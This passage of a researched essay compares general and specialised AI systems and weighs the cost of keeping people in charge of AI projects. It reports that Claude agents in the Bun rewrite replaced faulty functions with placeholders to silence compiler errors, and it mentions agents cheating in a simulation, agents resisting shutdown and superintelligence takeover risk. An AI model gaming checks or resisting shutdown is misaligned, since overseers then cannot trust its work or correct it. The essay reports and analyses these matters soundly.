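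If understanding isn't enough, developers might still find a safer goal. Genewein and colleagues discuss agents that seek knowledge by choosing the actions they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. In theory, such an agent would lose interest in fooling its own sensors, avoid irreversible changes, and have reason to cooperate, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. But the proposal doesn't rule out harmful experiments on people, which could also be very informative. Genewein and colleagues also say that there are known theoretical solutions to agents resisting shutdown, but that turning these into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge.

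#### One system or many

Checking one system may be easier than checking many. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, any of which might interact badly, and a large group can behave in ways that no pair does. Genewein and colleagues call the dynamics of such groups "poorly understood", although they do not conclude that a single system would be safer. Bostrom came closer to that conclusion in *Superintelligence*. He worried that competition among many AI systems could erode much of what people value even if nobody wanted that, whereas a single dominant decision-maker could prevent it.

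In a recent essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Scott Alexander considers a godlike AI that people are satisfied is fully aligned, meaning that its goals are good. He would prefer to let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and suggests simply asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent.

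Her objection applies to the whole argument for a single system. People may have less to check, but the check has to succeed because nothing else is strong enough to correct a mistake. At the simulated conference, other agents objected to the cheating, and the researchers who ran the simulation thought they could have contained it if those agents had been able to penalise the cheats or alert the experimenters. A single model is also seldom run as a single system. A company may run thousands of copies at once, and they can interact as unpredictably as different models do while sharing the same flaws.

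#### Defence against other dangers

An aligned superintelligence might also protect people from dangers that tools can't handle, including other AI systems. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a cautious version of this view held by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to stay in control through monitoring, while aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from endangering the world.

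General models already do some defensive work. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how the most advanced systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, which were disclosed in October 2026 as part of an urgent effort to improve software security. The case supports Barak, but it also shows that defenders' advantage can be narrow, because an attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws. Advocates of bounded systems can cite the case too, since finding and fixing a flaw is a bounded task even if a general model does it.

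Barak himself thinks the world is not on course for the outcome he wants. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called, is much more pessimistic. *The Problem*, by its researchers Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction. If this is right, the defender itself would be the main threat.

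Another weakness of the argument is that it gives every developer a reason to hurry. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) discusses a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which responsible companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use the lead to work on safety, and release the system just before less careful companies caught up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that in practice this is the same as an openly domineering race for power, because both plans depend on the belief that "we are the good guys". If three companies all believe this about themselves, each has a reason to speed up, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety research shrinks.

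### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In autumn 2026, AI leaders began to quarrel publicly over these arguments. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, lectured at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take more and more control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

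*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it take over becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

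Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI. In 2024, he suggested that AI systems might eventually lead research and give orders to human scientists, reversing the roles of the chemist and her model. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

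Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, disagreed with Amodei, writing that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On the day Mills's article appeared, Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused rivals of using phrases like "human control" as slogans while building much the same products.

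Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to keep supervising AI that builds the next generation of AI, an issue his company already faces. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code by September.

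Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handing over control, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit about it.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but many projects fall between his two cases. The agent that cleans the river is completing a task, but if it pays the bottling plant to change its packaging, it may also be deciding which of the plant's workers lose their jobs. A town council might reasonably think that decision belonged to the council.

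The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar limit. Companies can count crashes because cars make the same kinds of journey millions of times, and a city that dislikes the results can take the cars off the road. There is no comparable record for an AI that allocates a country's resources, and if it controlled enough of them, nobody could withdraw it. The comparison therefore works best for repeated tasks with measurable results, many of which bounded systems can do.

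None of the executives publicly defended a general handover. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know people don't want one but have nothing better to propose. The only better alternative he knows of is the one Aguirre recommends for now, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

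## Whether general systems outperform specialised ones

Much of the case for general systems assumes that they will outperform specialised ones. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre doubts that people need general systems for most purposes. He points out that some of the most capable AI systems, including those that recognise speech, play games or make scientific predictions, are narrow and already superhuman at their tasks. He accepts that their narrowness may leave them with weaknesses in unusual cases.

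Branwen's proof about agents and tools doesn't settle this, because it concerns autonomy and not generality.

### Why breadth might help or hurt

Ngo argued that merging services that need the same faculties is more efficient. Suppose, for example, that ten specialist models each need 100 units of computing to train, and 60 of those units go to skills that all ten share. Training them separately takes 1,000 units. A single model that learns the shared skills once takes 60 + (10 × 40) = 460 units, so its developer can spend the other 540 improving it. The single model may also do well in fields with little data, because it has already learned much of what it needs from other fields. A company can also raise far more money to train one product for a billion users than to train a model of plastic-eating enzymes.

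The comparison may change if the tasks have little in common, or if learning one makes a model worse at another. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, argue that this is normally the case. They think even people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

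Goldfeder and colleagues' mathematical argument uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less available for each task as the number of tasks grows, and almost none if the number is infinite. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data.

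The no free lunch theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. It is a good argument against a system meant to solve every possible problem, but few people are trying to build one. The problems people care about have a lot in common, since most involve language, quantities or physical causes.

Negative transfer is a more serious difficulty. It happens when tasks compete for a model's limited capacity, or when training on one task changes the model's parameters in ways that harm its performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry could fold proteins as well as a specialist, unless it specialised internally. But many large models already specialise internally by routing each query to a subset of their parameters. If routing counts as specialisation, a single model that does most kinds of work can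 have the advantages of specialisation.

The goal Goldfeder and colleagues recommend is also broader than their paper's title suggests. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks they can't. Its developers would measure it by how fast it learns. Most people would call that a general system. The researchers expect it to consist of many specialised modules, so their dispute with companies like OpenAI is partly about design.

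They also accept AI's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human expertise. They expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from working only on proteins.

#### Small experts and a coordinator

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, make a more practical case for specialists. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already built formal structures that make reasoning easy to check. For other fields, they propose building such structures first. One example is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as "aspirin may treat heart attacks". They would then use these structures to train small models, and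 they call the result domain-specific superintelligence.

To cover many fields, a small general model would split each request and send the parts to specialised models. A question about a new drug might go to a biochemistry model and a legal one. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that each service would also have limited knowledge. The general model would still need enough knowledge to choose the right specialised models for each question.

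Belova and colleagues also expect large energy savings, because only the relevant small models would run. This advantage is real, but falling prices make it less important. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen since 2023, one of five to ten times a year and one of about thirteen. Small models get cheaper too, so a specialist may always cost a hundredth as much as a general model. But a chemist with one question won't care about the difference between a cent and a hundredth of a cent. A hospital with millions of questions might, as might anyone who wants to run a model on a phone.

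### What makes a system specialised

Developers can specialise a system through its data, usually by training a general model further on material from one field, such as medical questions. They can also design the network around one problem, as AlphaFold's developers did. Or they can leave the model general and have it call a specialised program, as in Agent Rosetta, where the model runs protein-design software.

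Comparisons often mix up these kinds of specialisation. A medical chatbot may beat a general one because of its training, or because of a search tool that the general model could use just as well. Agent Rosetta combines a general model with a narrow program, so its successes count for both. To find out what one kind of specialisation contributes, researchers have to hold the others fixed, along with the computing budget and the date, and few comparisons do this.

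### Proteins and hurricanes

AlphaFold's developers could train it on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Goldfeder and colleagues credit its dramatic gains to training and design choices that suited this one task. Its success is very good evidence that a narrow system can transform a field. Because the methods it outperformed were also specialised, it is much weaker evidence that a general system trained at the same expense would have done worse.

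Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official storm-track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days ahead in the season up to 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). It also beat every other publicly available model in the comparison, which covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

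On storm strength, it only matched the official forecasts. The most accurate guidance came from an aid that combines the best models and corrects their biases as it goes. A specialist's skill can also be narrow. A European AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple average of past storms.

Human forecasters also still add steadiness, which the error figures don't measure. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around, while the official ones moved steadily east. The Hurricane Center accepts slightly larger errors in exchange for steadiness because officials have to decide whether to evacuate people. So part of the 30% may reflect the forecasters' aim of keeping forecasts steady as well as accurate.

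The way DeepMind built its storm model is some of the best evidence for breadth. Forecasters used to need coarse global models to predict a storm's track, which depends on winds across the whole planet, and detailed local models to predict its strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both. Its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. That is not many storms to learn from, but the model could presumably learn much of what steers them from ordinary weather.

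On storms from 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind's storm model made three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones. It used data 100 times coarser than traditional models use, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't yet fully understand how the model does this. The model is still narrow by ordinary standards, since it can't do other storm-related tasks such as writing an evacuation order, but it is broader than the models it replaced and beat them at both of their specialities.

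These figures show that a specialised system can beat human experts and other specialised systems, which supports Aguirre's claim that narrow tools can be superhuman. None of them compares a weather model with a general AI system.

### Medicine

Medicine allows more direct comparisons, because developers have made medical versions of general models. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) describes one based on QwQ, a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers followed chains of up to three links through a medical knowledge graph and had another model turn each chain into a question. One chain might run from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia. They then trained QwQ on 24,000 of these questions, with worked reasoning.

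They then wrote 3,675 test questions in the same way, covering 15 groups of diseases. Their medical model beat two much larger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was widest on rarer conditions and small on common ones such as cancers and heart disease, which appear more often in ordinary text.

The test favoured the medical model, so the result is not a clear win for specialisation. The test questions came from the same graph as the model's training questions. Dedhia and colleagues removed training questions that followed the same chain as a test question, but kept those that only shared links with one. They took a majority vote among many attempts by their own model, but counted only the first answer from o3 and Gemini. The medical model also relied a good deal on general models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning it learned from.

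Tests written by other researchers are a fairer check. The figures below compare QwQ before and after medical training. Voting was used in both cases, so data is the only kind of specialisation that changed.

| Test | General QwQ | After medical training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.09% | 85.39% | −1.70 |
| PubMedQA | 78.02% | 78.19% | +0.17 |
| MedMCQA | 71.62% | 73.25% | +1.63 |
| MMLU, medical questions | 91.56% | 92.90% | +1.34 |

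The average gain is about a third of a percentage point. Dedhia and colleagues reply that these tests mostly measure recall, while their method teaches a model to combine facts. They may be right, but then the evidence for a large gain comes almost entirely from their own test.

Related work on other models is somewhat more favourable to specialised data. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 78.1% to 89.5% after similar training in neuroscience. However, the model's knowledge is limited to what its source textbook covers, which excludes newer ideas.

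*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma, Google's medical model, with general Gemma 3 models of the same size. MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests, so negative transfer was mild. On medical images, it beat substantially larger general models. Larger and more expensive models often did better overall, but the most expensive cost 500 times as much to run as the smallest MedGemma. An older comparison, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, found a similar trade-off. A medical model with 8 billion parameters gave less clinically relevant answers than GPT-4o to open-ended questions, but scored five percentage points higher on factual accuracy.

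#### When doctors compare finished products

Comparisons of the AI products available to doctors have produced conflicting results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US physicians assessed answers in their own specialities without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and rated its answers more accurate, more useful and better sourced.

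However, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports a blinded study at several hospitals in which specialists rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in the EU. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models also outperformed two clinical tools, including on real questions from clinicians.

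The source of the questions may explain some of the conflict. The evaluation that favoured OpenEvidence used questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and its researchers note that a study with the opposite result drew its questions from a company's ChatGPT system. People learn what a tool does well and tend to ask it those kinds of questions, so each study may have favoured the type of system its questions came from. A better test would collect questions from clinics before anyone had chosen a system.

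These products are also poor examples of narrow AI. Doctorina, the system that *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* evaluates, consists of clinical components built around general-purpose language technology. The same paper cites tests in which clinical agents, which also add components to general models, were modestly more accurate than the models alone, but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took more than twice as long.

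Medical training helps most when the model has to be small or the task is unusual, such as reading scans. For broad clinical questions, the best general models perform about as well as specialised products, and nobody has shown that either is consistently better.

### Mathematics

General models have made their clearest gains in mathematics. Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof, and the systems then ran for two to three days.

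A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

Google DeepMind gave this version of Gemini a collection of good solutions, some hints about olympiad problems, and extra training on proofs. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. But a DeepMind researcher said in an update to the article that a version without olympiad problems or instructions could get the same gold-medal score. OpenAI's model, which the company described as a general reasoning system, also scored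 35 points that year.

So specialised training in mathematical reasoning probably helped, while coaching for the olympiad mattered little. The comparison isn't like for like, because the general system's result came after another year of progress, and nobody has published what AlphaProof would have scored in 2025 with the same resources. Still, the company with perhaps the best specialised system got a better result from a general one, and no longer needed experts to translate the questions. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

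#### The unit distance problem

Olympiad problems have known answers. In May 2026 a general model solved a famous problem that didn't. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three square grid give 12 pairs. With a cleverly scaled grid, Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow about as fast as

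*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the exponent would always have to approach 1.

OpenAI's model proved him wrong by constructing ever larger arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that *δ* can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs per point rises by about 21% each time the number of points grows a million-fold, however large the arrangement is.

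The proof depends on algebraic number theory, which most people working on the problem had little reason to use. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, which the model replaced with an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify the proof and comment on it. Sawin explains there that switching to any single other number system gives only Erdős's old result, so there was no sign that the idea would lead anywhere. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample with a sequence of number systems, but had avoided letting their complexity grow because such arguments are hard to control and often fail.

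OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built it a special procedure for searching through proofs, or targeted it at this problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős problems in an evaluation. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the writing. By this description, the model was not a dedicated mathematics system like AlphaProof, but OpenAI does not specify how much mathematics it had seen in training, which was presumably a great deal.

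The mathematicians partly credit the model's breadth. Thomas Bloom notes that a human solver would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory. He thinks AI does well by combining wide technical knowledge with superhuman patience. Daniel Litt suggests that specialisation among mathematicians has caused them to miss some good results.

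But the breadth that mattered here was within mathematics. A system that knew number theory and geometry but nothing about law or cooking might have found the same proof. The result is therefore strong evidence against very narrow tools, such as a system that knows only geometry, but weaker evidence against a specialist that covers all of mathematics. It also supports generality but not autonomy in the outside world. The model answered a question somebody had given it, which Aguirre's limits would allow and Drexler would call a bounded task.

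Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof that Erdős was right, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He still expected AI to soon solve many problems that would be harder to explain away. Genewein and colleagues have since listed several such results, including a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time.

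Narrow tools still played a part in the unit distance result. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes how AI agents translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, taking only two earlier theorems as given. Lean checks proofs far more reliably than a language model does, though it cannot invent a proof about number fields. A general model that can call such a program gets the benefits of both.

### Which kind of system suits which task

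Specialised systems do best where people can specify the task exactly and have plenty of data on it. A storm forecast always starts from the same kinds of measurement and ends with a position and a wind speed, which can soon be checked against the actual storm. Knowledge of unrelated subjects wouldn't improve it. General models overtook specialised ones on olympiad proofs, which can also be marked clearly, so clear marking alone isn't enough to keep specialised systems ahead. Each olympiad problem is new, is stated in words, and may call for any method. Specialised systems seem most likely to keep their lead where the inputs and outputs are of the same kind in every case.

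Scarce data can favour either kind of system. Genewein and colleagues' account of built-in assumptions suggests that narrow systems should do better when data or computing power is limited, and MedGemma's results for its size fit this. But DeepMind's hurricane model had few recorded storms to learn from, and training on weather data from around the world made up for the shortage. The wider data helped because they were relevant to hurricanes, so a developer with little data may do best with a system that covers a whole field but nothing outside it.

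General systems have the advantage on tasks that combine knowledge from several fields. Belova and colleagues could reply that a coordinator can consult several experts, but the unit distance problem suggests that it may not identify the right ones. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody had a reason to assemble one. A coordinator given a question about points on a flat surface would likewise have had no obvious reason to consult an expert on number fields. Consulting every expert on every question would use up much of the energy saving. A model that holds all the knowledge can make the connection while it works.

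This is a problem for proposals that limit what a system knows, such as Mateusz's. It is much less of a problem for Drexler, who is willing to give a narrow task to a model with very broad knowledge, or for Bengio, whose predictor would be general.

A general system may be more useful when nobody has identified the problem yet. The chemist's protein model can rank enzymes for acid tolerance, but it couldn't have identified acid as the reason the process was expensive. A general model could at least read the plant's accounts and suggest it. None of the tests described here compares how well the two kinds of system find problems, because somebody had already set the task in each test. Litt observes that the best independent mathematics by AI has come from working through long lists of existing problems, whereas human mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand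 them deeply. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions too. If so, a general system will probably be the one asking them, since nobody can choose the right specialist before they know what the problem is.

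## What is lost when people set goals and approve steps

The bounded route keeps people in the project whichever kind of model does the technical work, and people are slow and make mistakes. How much delay and error they add depends mostly on which decisions they keep. The chemist could set the goal and leave the rest to the system. She could also choose among finished designs, or approve every step before it takes effect, as Mateusz wants for his laboratory assistant's experiments.

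Setting the goal takes a person a few hours, however long the project becomes. Choosing among designs takes longer because she has to read them, but the system can discard the worst before she starts. The time she spends approving steps grows with the number of steps. At five minutes each, 1,000 approvals take about 83 hours.

The system also has to wait until she is at her desk. If she works from nine to five on weekdays and a step finishes at a random time of the week, the average wait is about 15 hours. She can avoid much of this waiting by approving a rule in advance. For example, halving the temperature range after each enzyme test requires a decision every time, but she can approve the method once and let a program run all six tests.

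### The limit on speed

Suppose a project used to take people 100 hours, and AI can do the same work 100 times as fast. If people still do 20 of those hours, AI does the other 80 in 0.8 hours. The project then takes 20.8 hours, about 4.8 times as fast as before. If people keep only 2 hours, the project takes 2.98 hours, about 34 times as fast as before.

In general, if people keep a share *h* of the original time and AI speeds up the rest by a factor *s*, then

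total gain = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. If people keep a share *h* of the work, the total speedup can't exceed 1/*h*, however fast AI becomes. People who keep a fifth of the work can go at most five times as fast.

| Hours people keep, out of 100 | Gain if AI is 10 times as fast | Gain if AI is 100 times as fast | Gain if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
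|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |
| 0.2 (12 minutes) | 9.8 | 83 | 334 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Keeping a person involved therefore slows a project down more as AI gets faster. If she keeps two hours of the work, the project takes 18% longer than it would without her when AI is ten times as fast as people, and about 21 times as long when AI is 1,000 times as fast.

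The formula assumes that people and AI take turns, but the chemist can read one plan while the system works on another. If she runs ten projects at once, the machines may never be idle. She will finish more projects in a year that way, but she won't finish any particular one sooner. The formula also leaves out approvals, which add work that wasn't in the original project. If she keeps 2 hours of the original work and adds 83 hours of approvals, the project takes 86 hours, and she gains little from AI that is 100 times as fast as she is.

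### When experiments set the pace

Sometimes the slowest part of a project is a physical process. Suppose 30 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow and enzymes to react. If people keep 2 hours of work and AI does the other 68 hours 100 times as fast, the project takes 32.7 hours. If AI also did the people's 2 hours, it would still take 30.7 hours. If the chemist does her reading while a batch is running, she may not delay the project at all.

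Full autonomy may add little speed in laboratory science and medicine as long as experiments and clinical trials take most of the time. This could change if AI learns to predict results well enough to skip many experiments, because waiting for people to be at work would then take up a larger share of the remaining time.

Software and mathematics involve much less of this waiting, because a computer can test a program in minutes and a proof needs no laboratory. People are more likely to be the bottleneck in these fields, and two projects from 2026 show how much of the work they can now hand to AI.

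### Bun: one engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that had been causing crashes. The project took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

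Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his estimate doesn't look inflated. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

Sumner first decided to translate everything at once and keep the program's structure. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Then he tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. In the full run, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

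For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began using commands that interfered with each other's work, so he had those commands banned. Later, some copies got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Finally, he checked that the tests had run, tried the program himself and merged the new code.

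He could not have approved every step. The agents saved 6,502 sets of changes, and reviewing each for five minutes would have taken him more than 13 working weeks. In the busiest hour they saved 695, which would have left him about five seconds for each.

If Sumner worked ten hours a day, he put in 110 hours, a little under 2% of the roughly 6,000 the job would otherwise have taken. That figure leaves out the work people had already done on Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Because the tests were in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. The suite served as a specification far more detailed than anything he could have written in 11 days, and a team without one would probably have to supervise much more closely. Even with the suite, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

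His skill probably mattered too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the project an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents. Nobody has tested how well the same 64 copies would have done under someone who didn't know Bun.

### Cohen–Lenstra: a mathematician who came in after the proof

In mathematics, human involvement ranges from almost none to long exchanges that lead to new proof strategies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A result Google DeepMind released in December 2026 falls in between.

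Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in many larger number systems. An object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups, including those for imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems you get by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions. They predicted that, across these fields, the number of elements in the class group whose fifth power is the identity would average exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for cubes in 1971, but for fifth powers they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit.

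Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved that the average is 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and DeepMind, guided the agents to the discovery. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes his guidance, drawing on the paper's section about it.

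The agents first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then proved that the average is limited. The researchers urged them to find the exact value, which they did with methods from ergodic theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Pagano understood the argument well enough to see its main idea only after the agents had reached this result. He generalised the idea into a method for every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the results in a second paper. Another Google system, Aletheia2, used it to improve a bound for seventh powers.

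Pagano doesn't seem to have supplied the central idea of the main proof. He contributed most afterwards, by turning the proof into a method that produced several more results. The agents also didn't have to wait for him to understand each stage before starting the next, as they would have if he had been approving their steps.

It isn't clear how much would have been lost without Pagano. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google had posted six papers by Cogentic a week earlier, with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. The agents can evidently make discoveries alone, but nobody has reported whether they would have found his generalisation.

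Choosing among finished results can take more human effort than this. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* describes how an earlier version of Aletheia attempted 700 problems that a database of Erdős's questions listed as open, and produced 212 candidate solutions. AI checks and human experts then narrowed these down, and the project addressed 13 of the problems. Only five of the solutions seemed new, since mathematicians had already published solutions to the other eight problems. Programs like Lean can do much of that sorting in mathematics, but few other fields have similar tools.

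### When people improve the result

The delay might be worthwhile if people made the result better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

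The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the two together reached 90%. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

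Letting a person override an AI can make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a person overrides it in ten of them. If she corrects three of its five mistakes, her other seven overrides make correct answers wrong, and the score drops to 91. She has to be right in more than half of her overrides to improve the score, which gets harder as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

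Most of those experiments predate generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 newer papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The results were similar. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller group of experiments that also tested AI alone, they fell short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. That comparison is a little harsh, because the better one is chosen after the results are known. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it favours giving people their own decisions to make over having them review all of the AI's.

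#### Doctors with AI

Trials with doctors give similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a later trial on patient care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

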